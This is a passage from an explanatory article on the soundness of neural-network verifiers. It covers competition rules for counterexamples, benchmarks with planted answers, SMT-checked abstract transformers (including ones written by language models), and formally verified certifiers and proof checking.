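A low penalty count doesn't establish soundness either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. That range can be too small, and the tool's own description calls these results unsound. SobolBox still reported 204 properties as proved and received only two penalties of any kind. The organisers can penalise a false proof when somebody produces a counterexample, but if nearly every input satisfies the property, people might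 never find one.

Counterexamples settle disputes between tools, so the rules for accepting them matter. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, to make up for rounding. As a result, a counterexample to a true property could be accepted. Suppose the example network's perturbation set is [−1.24999, 1.24999], where the margin over rival 2 is always at least 0.00001. An input tolerance of 0.0001 would admit x = −1.25005, where the margin is −0.00005. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both would count as correct.

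In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers ran it through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample could overturn another tool's proof. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

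This prevents a tolerance from enlarging the perturbation set, but it doesn't remove the difference between real and floating-point networks, because the reference program rounds too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid on one system and invalid on another. A verifier could then lose points for a proof that is correct for the real-number network.

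SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples, so it can expose a false proof even if every attack fails. The competition version had 60 properties of two networks, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others, Vibecheck to 39, PyRAT to seven and CORA to none. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, and it was the only one in the main track on which their tool was penalized.

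The benchmark built from logical formulas also has answers known in advance, with 50 true properties and 50 false ones. The organisers plan to explore using such answers directly to score future competitions. Even then, passing would only show that a tool handles those networks correctly.

### Proving the layer rules

Testing can find errors even when the correct answers aren't known. The ACT tool runs sampled inputs through the network and checks whether the resulting values fall within the bounds that the analysis computed. A value outside its bounds indicates an error or a rounding difference, but finding none doesn't prove that the rule is sound for other inputs.

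ConstraintFlow is a small programming language in which a designer writes an abstract transformer as equations between the bounds on a neuron's input and those on its output. A companion tool, ProveSound, passes the equations to Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Z3 either proves the transformer sound for every shape in the domain or returns a case in which it fails.

DeepPoly's upper line for an unstable ReLU shows what such a proof involves. The rule is unsound if there are numbers l < 0 < u, and an x between l and u, for which

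ReLU(x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

If x is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0, so the inequality is false. If x is zero or positive, the inequality rearranges to x > u, which is impossible because x is at most u. No such numbers exist, so the rule is sound for every neuron in every ReLU network. If a designer forgot to subtract l from x and wrote ux/(u − l), the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the supposed upper bound is 0.5 but the ReLU returns 1.

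In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used this check to let language models write the rules. The model receives a description of an operation and an abstract domain, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two examples of finished rules. It proposes several candidate rules. A program checks their syntax and types, and another model tries to repair any that fail. ProveSound then checks the valid ones.

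Gu and colleagues check whether each candidate rule passes, as most searches of this kind would, but they also compute a score for how far an unsound candidate is from being sound. Any sound rule scores zero. They return the best candidate so far to the language model with its score and counterexamples, and stop when a rule passes or the permitted attempts run out.

One of Gu and colleagues' test cases is HardSigmoid, which is 0 for inputs below −3, 1 for inputs above 3, and a straight line in between. They know of no earlier DeepPoly rule for it that is sound for all input ranges. The middle line, x/6 + 1/2, can't serve as an upper bound everywhere, because at x = −6 it is −0.5 while the function is 0. The constant bounds 0 and 1 would pass a soundness check, but they discard every relation to earlier neurons, so precision has to be tested separately. Gu and colleagues report that their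 rules match hand-written ones for common operations and remain precise for operations that had none.

A wrong rule doesn't pass the check, so we don't have to trust the language model. We still have to trust Z3, the translation of the rule into a formula, and the compiler that turns the rule into a running program. The proof treats the bounds as real numbers, so it doesn't show that the program rounds them safely. It also doesn't rule out errors elsewhere in the verifier, such as misreading the network file or omitting part of the perturbation set from the search.

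### Proving the program, or checking each proof

The certifier's code can be verified as well. Murray, Tobler and co-authors report doing this for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but computing the spectral norm of one CIFAR-10 layer took tens of hours. The program meets its specification, but the specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, not the network as it runs. The false certificates that Murray found at tiny radii came from this certifier.

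The theory behind Murray's own certifier does include floating-point execution, and Murray proved the numbered results in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a formal proof. But the certifier that produced the experimental results is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has verified. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of Tobler and co-authors' verified program on three image networks, which is good evidence that this part is correct but not a proof. The certifier computes the CIFAR-10 norms in seconds instead of tens of hours because it does most of the calculations in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error.

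Murray developed the Rocq proofs with the help of AI tools. Rocq checks the steps, which leaves the reader to check the definitions, the theorem statements, and a few standard facts about spectral norms that the development assumes. The underlying mathematics covers every order of addition, but the formal proof covers only sums taken one term after another.

Verifying a large tool such as α,β-CROWN in this way would be far harder, and its developers keep changing it. The tool could instead write out a proof for each certificate, for a much smaller program to check. The verifier then wouldn't need to be free of errors, because a wrong result should fail the check.

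For the example network, a file containing the branch-and-bound proof would record the split into x ≥ 0 and x < 0, the lines around each ReLU, and the multiplier β = 1.5, which proves that the margin over rival 2 is positive when x ≥ 0. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover the whole set, that each line is valid and that the arithmetic is right. It wouldn't have to search for β or decide which neuron to split. For a hard property, the file could contain millions of cases, so checking it might still take a long time.

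Tools in the competition must currently provide evidence only when they refute a property. When they prove one, they only report success. Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on proof generation and name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. A proof checker would have to be correct, including the part that reads the network and the property. If it follows the rules of real arithmetic, its approval would not show that the property holds for the deployed network, which rounds its calculations.
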